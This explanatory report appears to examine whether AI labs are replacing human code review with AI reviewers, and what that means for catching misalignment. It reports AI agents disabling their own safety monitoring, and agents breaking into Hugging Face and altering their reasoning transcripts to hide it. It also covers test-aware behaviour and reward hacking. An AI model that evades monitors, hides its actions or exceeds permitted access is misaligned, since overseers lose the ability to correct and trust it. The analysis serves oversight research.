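While pushing its engineers to use AI, Amazon has added human approval after failures, although it disputes how much AI contributed to them. In December 2025, an error interrupted a service that its cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times blamed AI, but Amazon blamed an employee's misconfigured access controls and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. Even so, it introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

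In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour breakdown that locked shoppers out of checkout. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays a Financial Times report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to make junior and mid-level engineers get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune that it had no such requirement. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that only one involved AI, in which an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

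Internal documents suggest that managers were more worried about AI than this. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a note in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. An early draft of a meeting document also listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, but someone deleted the mention before the meeting.

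NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that Amazon had also announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 of its most important systems. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. If the rule applied to every engineer, Amazon could truthfully deny adding approvals specifically for those who use AI tools. The reported senior sign-off is still disputed, but there is good evidence that Amazon increased human review in general. It did so while planning to spend $200 billion in a year, much of it on AI, and after cutting about 30,000 corporate jobs in October and January.

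Amazon had strong reasons to act. Shoppers couldn't buy anything, more than 22,000 people reported problems to an outage-tracking website, and the company could identify the change that caused the problem. Even so, it reportedly added the two reviews only for its most important systems and for 90 days. An AI lab whose new model had picked up a subtle fault might have no outage to investigate.

### Mistakes that other people pay for

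When a lab decides whether review pays, it counts only the losses it expects to bear itself, so it may leave out harm to other people and faults it never discovers. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about AI and jobs, but argues that AI is unusual because some of its risks are unknown even to its developers. A lab can't estimate its losses from risks it doesn't know about.

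Suppose a change to a model's training has a 1% chance of causing serious misalignment, and a reviewer would notice the problem one time in five. If the problem gets through, the model does $10 billion of harm to other people. The lab loses $100 million, but only if someone traces the harm back to the lab, which happens one time in ten. Reviewing the change is then worth $20,000 to the lab (0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1 × $100 million) but about $20 million to everyone affected. If the review costs $100,000, the lab has no financial reason to do it.

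A lab can also misjudge how useful its reviews are when faults stay hidden. If it cuts review and sees no more failures than before, it may conclude that the reviews were a waste of time, even though the failures it sees may be mostly ones its tests would have caught anyway.

Making labs liable for the harm would help, but a company can't pay more than it is worth. A lab worth $500 billion would lose everything in a $1 trillion disaster, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent a $10 trillion one. *Insuring emerging risks* recommends expanding punitive damages to deal with uninsurable catastrophic risks. A witness in Canada's parliament (openparliament.ca) called liability useful but said it didn't resolve the biggest concerns. One difficulty was that rules for one sector are a poor fit for a general-purpose system that can help with both drug discovery and hacking.

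Courts and customers also have to know that something went wrong. Toner and colleagues found that public information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. If a flawed model damages only its successor, outsiders may never hear about it. Narayanan and Kapoor say races to the bottom happen in conditions much like these, where companies can leave other people to bear the consequences.

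Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that some dangers can arise before businesses adopt AI. They wrote in May 2026 that an attacker can misuse AI without first going through slow organisational change. For misaligned AI, they rely mainly on control, which means limiting what a system can do regardless of its aims. In their 2025 guide, they write that control doesn't seem particularly hard. If they are right, hidden misalignment is less dangerous than the example suggests. But a lab has to keep the limits working, and when AI writes most of the lab's code, it may write some of the code that enforces them.

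A lab that harms outsiders can suffer for it once people find out. OpenAI restricted some of its own research in summer 2026 after safety incidents, so labs sometimes react strongly to failures that haven't ruined a product. The risk of being found out gives labs some reason to prevent dramatic incidents, but much less reason to look for faults that nobody has noticed.

### Which approvals self-interest protects

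Approvals in AI research differ in how much a mistake harms the lab and how soon the lab notices it. The ratings in the table are rough judgements based on those two things.

| Decision that needs approval | Main cost of a mistake | When the lab notices | How well self-interest protects review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an internal tool | A few hours of repairs | Hours or days | Weakly, because mistakes are cheap |
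| Running a small experiment | Some wasted computing | Days | Weakly, because mistakes are cheap |
| Using a result in the main model | Months of work on a technique that fails | When the technique fails at a larger scale | Strongly |
| Starting a large training run | Weeks of computing, or a second run | During the run or soon after | Strongly, unless delay costs even more |
| Changing training in ways that could affect a model's aims | Misalignment that may harm outsiders | Late or never | Weakly |
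| Changing the software that monitors AI agents | Other failures go unnoticed | Late or never | Weakly |
| Letting staff use a new model for research | Hidden faults spread to its successor | Late or never | Weakly |
| Releasing a model | Lost customers, lawsuits, harm to outsiders | Soon, if customers are affected | Strongly for faults that customers notice |

Losing human review of internal tools and small experiments may not matter much, because mistakes there do little harm. Losing human sign-off on decisions that affect a model's aims, its monitoring and its use inside the lab is more worrying, because firms have only a weak self-interested reason to keep it, even though mistakes there could be very serious.

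Routine and dangerous changes can look alike, so a lab that exempts routine changes from review could exempt some dangerous ones by accident. But an engineer who reads training code to avoid wasting a $100 million run may also notice a fault that would have affected the model's aims. Review done for commercial reasons therefore provides some safety, especially if reviewers read the code and don't just look at test scores.

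Even a lab with a strong financial interest in avoiding failed training runs only needs faults to be caught in time, whether by a person or an AI. If an AI reviewer found as many costly faults for less money, the interest that now leads the lab to keep its human reviewers would give it a reason to replace them.

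## The case that automated review can replace human review

AI systems can already review code faster and more cheaply than people. If they also find at least as many faults, competition could push labs to reduce or drop human sign-off without weakening the checks on their research.

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) makes this case for software in general. He cites research at Microsoft that found human reviews did not catch deep logic errors and were mainly useful for sharing knowledge and keeping code easy to maintain. He expects people to do no better with AI-written code, because an agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines containing an error that nobody would spot by reading them.

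Monperrus would let AI reviewers approve most code changes and refer uncertain cases to a person. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of design, and code for which the law requires a named person to take responsibility. His paper presents no new data, and much of its evidence is that agents can fix most of the reported bugs in a standard test. Those agents are given a report of the bug, whereas a reviewer has to find out whether there is one.

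### How the labs use AI reviewers

Anthropic runs an AI reviewer on nearly every change to its code. The company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes how several agents look for bugs in parallel, try to rule out false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. After Anthropic introduced the system, the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong. In one case, the agents flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's authentication, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught the problem themselves.

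At a conference in June 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, described how several Claude instances with different personas review each change together and catch "pretty much every bug" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*). A person still approves the change. If most changes go through this way, Anthropic has kept human sign-off while handing much of the review to AI.

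An average AI review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, what a lab might pay for five minutes of an engineer's time. In the earlier example, replacing two days of human review with a 20-minute AI review would shorten the automated cycle from 2.8 days to about 0.84, assuming eight-hour days. The lab would gain nearly all the speed of dropping review, and the AI would still check every change.

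One team at OpenAI has made human review and sign-off optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three engineers, later seven, built an internal product of about a million lines of code in five months without writing any by hand. The agent that writes a change has other agents review it, revises it until they approve it, and often merges it. Lopopolo explains that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That may be true of a product whose few hundred users can report its faults, but a fault in training code can be much harder to correct.

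OpenAI's agents also used to stop and ask a person's permission before doing anything outside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second agent now decides on these requests in most of the company's internal use of its Codex desktop app. In the paper's illustration, agents take 10,000 actions, 720 of which would have needed a person's permission. The second agent approves 713 and refuses seven, and only three of the refusals end with a question to the user.

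Having a second agent approve actions instead of a human may be safer than it sounds, because constant approval requests had led some users to approve actions they didn't understand or to turn the restrictions off. In tests, the second agent blocked about 90% of simulated actions that overstepped an agent's task. But Trębacz and colleagues caution that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

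### How many bugs AI reviewers find

Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. It found that running the reviewer on every change would have caught about a third of these bugs before they reached users. People had already let all of them through, so the figure is not a general catch rate.

Suppose a lab's code contains 100 bugs and human reviewers catch 70. If an AI reviewer catches ten of the other 30, adding it to human review raises the total to 80. But this doesn't show how many of the first 70 the AI would have caught. Without human review, it would still find 80 bugs if it caught all of those 70, but only 45 if it caught half of them.

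In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to review 1,000 past changes to open-source software. Each change contained a bug that people had later confirmed, and the researchers had the agents review the changes without telling them about the bugs. An agent succeeded if the bug was among its five most serious findings. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change merged and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards.

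At these rates, the AI in the example would find about 56 of the 70 bugs that people catch and 19 of the 30 that they miss. That makes 75 in total, slightly more than people find, so a lab could replace people with the AI and find no fewer bugs. But people and AI together would find 89. Even if an AI reviewer is as good as a person, dropping the person can more than double the number of bugs that get through, in this case from 11 to 25.

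AI reviewers are improving fast. The best overall score rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months. However, performance fell by up to 25.5% on private code from a large company, partly because more of its bugs could be recognised only with knowledge of the wider project. AI labs' code is also private, though labs can give their reviewers more background. Agents also did worse on large, varied changes and were sometimes misled by comments in the code.

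*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) used a different set of bugs and found that the strongest agent caught only about a third of them. Catch rates therefore depend heavily on which bugs are in the test. Both tests also leave out any bug that nobody ever found.

An automated reviewer that works well as an assistant may need changes before it can work alone. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) explains that OpenAI accepted a few more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. If nobody else will read the code, a missed bug matters more, so a lab should accept more false alarms. The paper also warns that teams could start treating a clean automated review as a guarantee.

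### Counting the flaws that get through

Even a better reviewer can let more flaws through if it has much more to review. Suppose a lab makes 100 changes a month, 2% of them have a serious flaw, and human reviewers miss 30% of those flaws. On average, 0.6 flaws a month get through. With AI, the lab makes 1,000 changes a month, and an automated reviewer misses 20% of the flaws. If 2% of changes are still flawed, an average of four flaws a month get through. To keep the average at 0.6, the automated reviewer would have to catch 97% of the flaws.

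The number of flawed changes that pass review is the number of changes, times the share that are flawed, times the share of flawed changes that the reviewer misses. The table shows how this number varies.

| Case | Changes a month | Share flawed | Share of flaws missed | Flaws that pass each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People review | 100 | 2% | 30% | 0.6 |
| AI reviews | 1,000 | 2% | 20% | 4 |
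| AI reviewer catches 97% | 1,000 | 2% | 3% | 0.6 |
| AI also writes better code | 1,000 | 0.5% | 20% | 1 |
| AI writes much better code | 1,000 | 0.3% | 20% | 0.6 |
| AI reviewer shares the author's blind spots | 1,000 | 2% | 50% | 10 |

Better code can therefore make up for an imperfect reviewer. If AI made serious mistakes in only 0.3% of changes, catching 80% of them would be enough. But those mistakes might be subtler, so the reviewer might miss more than 20% of them.

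Counting flaws per month may also make automated review look worse than it is. If the 1,000 changes achieve as much as ten months of the old work, human reviewers would have let six flaws through for the same progress, compared with four for AI. The monthly count matters more if flaws take a long time to find. If the lab needs three months to discover and fix a flaw that got through, it will have about 12 unfixed flaws at any time, compared with 1.8 before. If AI shortens the three months to ten days, the lab will have about 1.3.

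Automated review also compares well with what a lab in a hurry might otherwise do. If people kept reviewing 100 changes a month and the other 900 merged without review, 18.6 flaws would get through. If AI reviewed all 1,000 changes and people also read the 100 riskiest, 2.6 would get through, assuming those 100 contained half the flaws and people caught 70% of the ones AI had missed.

Chan and colleagues say there is little data on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. They suggest that companies record how much AI-generated work turns out to be faulty and compare the results across levels of oversight. A lab would need this information to know whether replacing its human reviewers had made its research less reliable.

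### When author and reviewer share blind spots

If one AI reviewer catches 80% of flaws and the lab needs to catch 97%, the lab could use several reviewers. Two reviewers whose mistakes were unrelated would both miss only 4% of flaws (20% of 20%), and three would all miss only 0.8%. Monperrus proposes a similar system, in which several agents must all agree before a change goes through.

But the multiplication works only if the reviewers fail independently. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from the same family don't, because they share training data and design. Suppose every copy of a model misses the same 10% of flaws, and each copy also misses about 11% of the rest by chance. One copy misses 20% in total, two miss 11%, and three miss just over 10%. Adding more copies can't bring the total below 10%, so about two of the month's 20 flaws still get through.

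*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors are correlated, especially among more accurate models and models from the same developer. As AI reviewers improve, adding another may therefore help less than multiplying their error rates suggests.

OpenAI's reviewer and its code-writing agent use the same underlying model. In the 2025 article, Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer found a smaller share of known problems in AI-written code than in human-written code. Engineers also acted on 46% of its comments on AI-written changes, compared with 53% for human-written ones. Shared blind spots could explain both results, but so could differences between the mistakes people and AI make. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code.

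Models can also overrate their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated their own code fixes as more correct than identical fixes attributed to other models. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found little of this bias when models compared code without being told who wrote it, and traced much of what remained to surface features such as documentation. A lab may be able to remove much of the bias by hiding who wrote the code and standardising its format, but this would not help a model catch flaws it cannot recognise in anyone's code.

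Using a different model as the reviewer might help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of code and other text written by a Claude model, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by the other developer's best model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Because the errors were planted, the experiment also doesn't show whether a model overlooks its own mistakes.

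A lab might be reluctant to show secret research code to a rival's model. It could instead run an outside model on its own computers, but if that model were weaker, it might add little. In Song's experiment, a lightweight model from another developer did no better than the author's model.

People and AI also seem to share some blind spots. The best agent that Yang and colleagues tested did worse on bugs that human reviewers had missed than on bugs they had caught. But it still found most of the bugs they had missed, which suggests that people and AI often overlook different things. A human reviewer can therefore be useful even if AI catches a larger share of bugs.

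### Reading a summary instead of the work

People may be unable to read enough of the work for their review to matter. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) imagines 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens (pieces of text about as long as a word) every second, or almost a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand researchers reading full-time would get through about 86 million words a day, or one ten-thousandth of that. If the agents' output grew in line with the world's AI computing capacity, the share they could read would fall to about a millionth in four years.

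Lermen concludes that people could follow the research only through AI-written summaries. At 10,000 to one, a 250-word page would have to summarise 2.5 million tokens. A summary leaves out what its writer considers unimportant, so it will probably omit any fault the summarising model doesn't detect. The agent that sped up the document program might accurately report that the program was faster and passed its tests, without mentioning that it now skipped long files.

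Each extra round of summarising makes an important detail less likely to reach the reader. If each round shortens the text tenfold, shortening it by a factor of 10,000 takes four rounds. A detail that has a 90% chance of surviving each round then has a 66% chance of reaching the reader. Shortening the text by a factor of a million takes six rounds, which lowers the chance to 53%.

The problem may be smaller than the volume of text suggests, since much of the text would be routine or abandoned work. Research directors already depend on summaries from their staff. People could also read a random sample of the original work, although they would probably miss a fault that occurred only once.

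Staff also differ, so one might report what the others left out, whereas copies of the same model might all leave out the same thing. Lermen argues that automated oversight works only if the AI overseer is reliable and aligned, and producing such a system is one of the goals of alignment research. A lab that replaces human review now is therefore relying on a kind of system that researchers are still trying to build.

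### How a missed flaw could reach the next model

An AI reviewer that is excellent at finding bugs might still miss that a model is misaligned. A reviewer can trace a bug to specific lines of code, write a test that fails because of it, and check that the test passes after the repair. But a model's aims depend on billions of numbers adjusted during training, so no line of code shows them, and researchers have to infer them largely from what the model does.

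The training code may not even contain a bug. Suppose a lab rewards a model whenever a program it writes passes a set of tests, and the code that gives the rewards works as intended. The model might still learn to pass the tests by any means, including by writing programs that are otherwise useless. Someone who compared the training code with its specification would find nothing wrong.

Testing the finished model may not settle the matter either, because a model can recognise a test and behave differently. According to Lermen, Anthropic's Mythos Preview stated in only about 1% of transcripts from one set of tests that it was being tested, but its internal activity showed signs of this awareness in 29%. He also argues that AI will speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, because success at coding or mathematics is easier to score than honesty. For the same reason, developers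 can train an AI reviewer on thousands of confirmed bugs but have no similar collection of confirmed misaligned aims.

An unnoticed flaw can spread when a model helps build its successor. The current model may write some of the successor's training examples, grade its answers and review the code that trains it. If the current model is slightly biased toward impressive results over accurate ones, it may grade exaggerated answers higher, and the successor may learn to exaggerate too. The successor may then pass the flaw on when it helps train the next model.

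Suppose each new model has a 5% chance of picking up a serious flaw that its developers don't notice. If each later generation's checks catch an inherited flaw half the time, the chance that the current model has one settles at about 10%. But if the flaw prevents a model from recognising it in its successors, and nobody else checks, the flaw will never disappear, and the chance that the current model has one reaches 40% after ten generations. If generations also come faster, a lab will reach that point sooner and have less time to study each model.

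Flawed models could also interfere with the checks themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. It also thinks models might be aligned and capable enough to solve the problem, or wise enough to stop development if they couldn't. Today, a lab that discovers a misaligned model can retrain it, go back to an earlier one or pause, but Lermen fears a far more capable model could prevent all three.

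Human reviewers are no better than an AI at reading a model's aims from its code. But they don't inherit flaws from the model they are checking, so they may question something that every generation of AI reviewer has accepted. They lose much of this advantage if they see only what the AI reviewers report. A lab can measure how many bugs it misses without people much more easily than it can measure the loss of this independent check, so it could have good evidence for replacing them and still be making a serious mistake.

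## Whether human review is shrinking, and whether rivals are the reason

AI labs could cut human review for reasons unrelated to competition. For example, their models might now write better code, or their engineers might be tired of reviewing code.

The most detailed figures on review come from open-source software, because anyone can look up who reviewed each change. The labs publish a lot about how their staff use AI, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that no leading lab has published figures on whether people understand what its agents produce.

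### Review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues, who proposed audits of researchers' understanding, also analysed 2,135 projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code and review each other's changes. The projects belonged to 224 organisations, of which 179 were AI developers and the rest were larger organisations with some prominent AI projects. The researchers compared the period from October 2025 to June 2026 with the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common. Developers merged between 54,000 and 162,000 changes in each quarter.

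The study used two measures of review, neither of which shows whether reviewers understood the code. The first is the share of merged changes that a person other than the author formally reviewed. A reviewer can approve a change without reading it, so this is closer to a measure of human sign-off. The second is the number of comments people left on specific lines, per 1,000 lines of reviewed code. This is better evidence of actual review, although a careful reader may have nothing to say.

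Bodkin and colleagues treated 42 accounts separately because each had used automation to submit changes in bulk, merging at least 300 in a single quarter. They divided everyone else's changes by whether the changes showed signs of AI use, such as a label added by a coding agent.

| Type of change | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
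|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, no sign of AI | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary accounts, signs of AI | None found | 71% | None found | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

People reviewed 77% of changes from ordinary accounts in both periods, counting changes with and without signs of AI together. But in the later period, reviewers wrote less than half as many comments for the same amount of code.

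Part of the reason is that changes got longer. The average reviewed change with no sign of AI grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while the number of comments on it fell by only about a quarter. A longer change can contain more faults, so the drop in comments could still mean weaker review. However, the study counted every line, including those in program-generated files, which a reviewer might sensibly skip.

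High-volume accounts had a bigger effect on the share of changes that people reviewed. These accounts produced 5% of merged changes in early 2024 and 15% in spring 2026, and people reviewed far fewer of their changes. This lowered the overall share reviewed from 76% to 68%.

Established projects show no such fall. In the 332 projects that were active in every quarter of the study, people reviewed 49% of changes from high-volume accounts in early 2024 and 44% in June 2026. The share for all changes in these projects rose from 76% to 78%. The overall decline therefore came from projects that were newer or less consistently active. Human review may be shrinking partly because new projects start with less of it, even if nobody cuts it in established projects.

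Something similar could happen inside a lab when a team builds a new system with agents from the start. The OpenAI team that Lopopolo described made human review optional in this way. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) also describes how Brian Yang's team at OpenAI built ChatGPT's advertising product without any human-written code. The team used several layers of testing and handled reviews in batches. Yang warned about poor-quality code and unsafe actions by agents. Both teams were building products, so their methods may not be typical of how OpenAI handles research code.

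### How far the open-source figures apply to labs

Signs of AI use appeared in 17% of submitted changes in spring 2026. This is a minimum, because some coding tools leave no trace and some ways of merging code erase the traces that others leave. Many changes in the "no sign of AI" row may contain AI-written code. Regular contributors with no detected AI use were submitting 2.3 times as much code as in early 2024, which would be surprising if none of them used AI. The figure for all regular contributors was 2.8 times.

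This makes it hard to tell whether people review AI-written code less than human-written code. In the raw data, the review rate was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use. But when Bodkin and colleagues gave more weight to projects with more regular contributors, the gap disappeared, and in June 2026 both review rates were 78%. The lower rate for AI-written changes may therefore depend more on which projects they were in than on whether AI wrote them.

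The high-volume accounts are also hard to interpret, because the study did not look at what they submitted. If much of it was routine, a review rate of 20% might be harmless. Comments may have fallen partly because AI reviewers caught the easier mistakes before a person looked.

The study is good evidence that reviewers leave fewer comments per line when AI increases the amount of code. It is much weaker evidence about how carefully a lab checks a change that could ruin its next model, because a lab's training code is secret and its engineers may have more time and more reason to check it than open-source maintainers do.

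### What the labs' own figures measure

OpenAI found that people intervened in over half of its successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, which shows that people were still involved, especially in complex work. But a person can intervene without doing a review. For example, a researcher might notice from a chart that the agent had used the wrong dataset and tell it to start again without opening the code.

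The figure also leaves out failed tasks and those whose outcome the AI classifier couldn't determine. Bodkin and colleagues consider the intervention rate the closest thing the labs publish to a measure of understanding. But they note that it doesn't distinguish someone who understands the code from someone who just reacts when the output looks wrong.

The rate at which Anthropic staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude mid-task fell steadily in the year to June 2026. The company presents this as evidence that Claude's code works, but it could also mean that people are checking less.

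Suppose Claude makes a serious mistake in 40% of sessions, and staff notice and correct three-quarters of those mistakes, so they correct Claude in 30% of sessions. That rate would fall to 15% if Claude made half as many mistakes, or if it made just as many but staff noticed half as many.

Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. This figure depends on some of the same information, because another Claude model judged each session and counted it as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. Such a large rise probably does reflect better work, especially since models also improved quickly on outside benchmarks, but it can't show how many mistakes nobody noticed.

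Google DeepMind's figure covers a wider range of work. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that about 88% of the lab's code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute something. Like OpenAI's figure, this measures human involvement, not review. A person who wrote the request and never read the result could count as having steered the AI. The other 12% might still have had human sign-off, or even careful review, after the AI finished.

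Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 keynote in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and engineers approved it. If so, Google had kept human sign-off for most of its AI-written code, but the statement doesn't show how much of that code the engineers read.

### What lab staff say about reading code

Some researchers at OpenAI describe a large decline in human review. Daniel Selsam writes in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research that models carry out. Bodkin and colleagues quote him as saying that he barely looks at raw code anymore. His statement is about understanding as well as review, because he thinks researchers increasingly depend on models to find out what is going on.

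A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, roon, goes further in posts that Bodkin and colleagues quote, saying staff have "really no choice" but to have one copy of Astra read what another has produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. If that is typical of OpenAI, the company's researchers gave up much of their code review within about a year.

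In an earlier post, roon predicted that many developers would soon admit they no longer fully understood the code they submitted. The Decoder's *OpenAI developer predicts programmers will soon "declare bankruptcy"* reports that roon expected this to cause failures that were harder to fix than usual, but that people would eventually fix. That may be a reasonable expectation for ordinary software, where failures are usually visible.

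Selsam and roon are only two people, and Selsam wrote his statement to warn about the risks of AI. Researchers who still read every line of code have less reason to post about it. But Selsam and roon both work at the company they describe, and neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate how little code he read.

In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, published "Steps of AI Adoption", a guide to how organisations hand over work to agents. Bodkin and colleagues report that he wrote that Anthropic was on step 3 and "pushing toward 4". At step 3, development is automated, automatic reviews check the work, and people step in only when something needs their attention. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands of them run at a time.

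A month before he published the guide, Cherny said that a person still approved each change to Claude Code. That statement and the guide could both be true if Anthropic kept human sign-off but stopped expecting people to examine every change. The guide describes a way of working and gives no data on how often people at Anthropic read code. It is still unusually good evidence of intent, because Cherny presents less human involvement as the goal.

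The amount of work Cherny oversees also limits how much of it he could review. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted him saying he had submitted 27 changes in one day and 22 the next, all written by Claude. A colleague who spent an eight-hour day reviewing those 27 changes would have had about 18 minutes for each. By June, he was managing tens of thousands of agents on some days, according to *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code* (Goldman, 2026). With 10,000 agents, he would have less than three seconds for each in an eight-hour day.

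Depending on AI may also make people worse at review. Shen and Tamkin (2026), whose work Bodkin and colleagues discuss, ran randomised experiments in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it didn't make them significantly more efficient. These experiments measure understanding more directly than any figure the labs have published. But the developers were learning something new, so experienced researchers may lose less.

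### Safeguards missing inside labs

Other protections besides human review can also be weaker inside a lab than outside it. At a briefing in late September 2026, Alan Chan of GovAI said that models inside labs often hadn't gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Chan thought this might have contributed to some of the year's incidents, but he didn't name one.

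The companies have confirmed part of this. Gioino reports that OpenAI intentionally left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models also broke into three companies during tests, and Anthropic said they lacked the monitoring it applies to its released models. Chan's colleague Sam Manning said the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to hide what they did by changing their reasoning transcripts.

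These claims are about safeguards and testing, not sign-off, review or understanding. A lab could have all three while running a model without its usual restrictions. It might turn off the safeguards to find out what the model could do without them, which would be useful whether or not it had rivals. But missing safeguards make weak review more dangerous, because there is less to stop an agent whose mistake nobody has noticed. Chan also called the AI tools that investigators used to examine the agents' records "super, super unreliable", so the labs can't assume that AI will catch what people miss.

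### Five explanations for less review

The evidence suggests that people are reading a smaller share of the code, while human sign-off has lasted better. Competition is one of at least five possible reasons, and each would produce a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Better models need less checking | People review least where AI is most reliable, and faults that get through don't become more common |
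| Reading code is tedious | People keep approving changes but look less closely, even when they have time |
| Reviewers are scarce | People look less closely as each reviewer gets more code, and more closely if the amount falls |
| Managers want lower costs | Companies cut the hours they pay for, even where review delays nothing |
| Competitors are close | Review falls most in close races and before launches, and recovers if rivals slow down |

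Better models probably explain some of the decline. Anthropic's staff report that Claude's code has improved, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, engineers didn't reverse a larger share of changes after human review fell. People can also come to trust models faster than the evidence justifies. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was at first sceptical about giving agents full access to his computer but soon did, because the agent seemed to do reasonable things. No rival was forcing him to do this. He worried that other people would do the same and that problems could go unnoticed for weeks or months.

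Tedium as an explanation fits both Selsam's remark that researchers are losing the will to own their work and the open-source data for ordinary accounts, where people reviewed changes as often as before but commented less. In an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996), cited by Bodkin and colleagues, people checked automated systems more carefully when they felt accountable for their decisions. If tedium is the main problem, a lab could improve review without slowing its agents by making individuals answer for what they approve.

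A shortage of reviewers would also lead people to keep approving changes while commenting less. Checking whether reviewers were doing less work or had more code to cover is one way to separate the two explanations. In the open-source study, the number of active insiders (members or collaborators who submitted changes) grew about 2.5-fold between early 2024 and spring 2026. Reviewed code from ordinary accounts grew about 4.4-fold, and the number of comments doubled.

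Each insider therefore had about 1.8 times as much code to cover, and the number of comments per insider fell by about a fifth. The increase in code per person accounts for most of the fall in comments per line, which supports scarcity more than tedium as the explanation. The estimate is rough because people who aren't insiders can also review code, and insiders may spend different amounts of time on each project.

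People who work on review also tend to emphasise the scarcity of human attention. In the talk behind their 2025 article, Trębacz and colleagues warned that AI was producing more and more code while human attention was not necessarily growing as fast. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper argues that there isn't enough human attention to monitor all the agents that OpenAI and Anthropic hope to use for research. roon's comment that staff have no choice suggests that they think they can't keep up.

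Saving money is a less convincing explanation for reduced human review at the leading labs. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. A company willing to spend that much on agents is unlikely to drop an important review just to save an hour of an engineer's time. Cost may matter more at ordinary software companies, or at smaller AI developers that can't easily hire more reviewers.

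These explanations can all be true at once. An engineer might skim a change because it is long, the model is usually right, 20 more changes are waiting and a launch is due on Friday. There may be no single real reason, so it makes more sense to ask how much more carefully the engineer would have read the change if the lab had no close rival.

### How competition could make reviewers scarce

A lab that is short of reviewers can still keep review from shrinking. Suppose its engineers can read 10,000 lines of code a day and its agents write 50,000. The lab could hire more reviewers, have the agents write less, or let the engineers read only a fifth of the code. If the lab chooses not to slow the agents for fear that a rival might get ahead, competition is partly responsible for the shortage.

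A shortage of engineers' time can therefore be the immediate cause of weaker review, with competition as an indirect cause. Partly because of their rivals, managers might set ambitious research goals, buy more compute and encourage everyone to use agents, without ever discussing cuts to review. Engineers would then run out of time to read the code.

But a lab without close rivals could make the same choices, to earn more revenue or meet an internal target. Showing that competition caused the shortage would require evidence that the lab would have run fewer agents without rivals.

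### Review in projects with no race to win

If review also shrinks in projects without rivals, competition can't be a necessary cause. One example is an open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which agents run experiments on training a small model with a single AI chip. An experiment of that size can't put its owner ahead of OpenAI. Bodkin and colleagues say open-source projects like this have already shown research loops with no human review of the intermediate work. People may leave agents unsupervised just because it is convenient or interesting, especially when mistakes do little harm.

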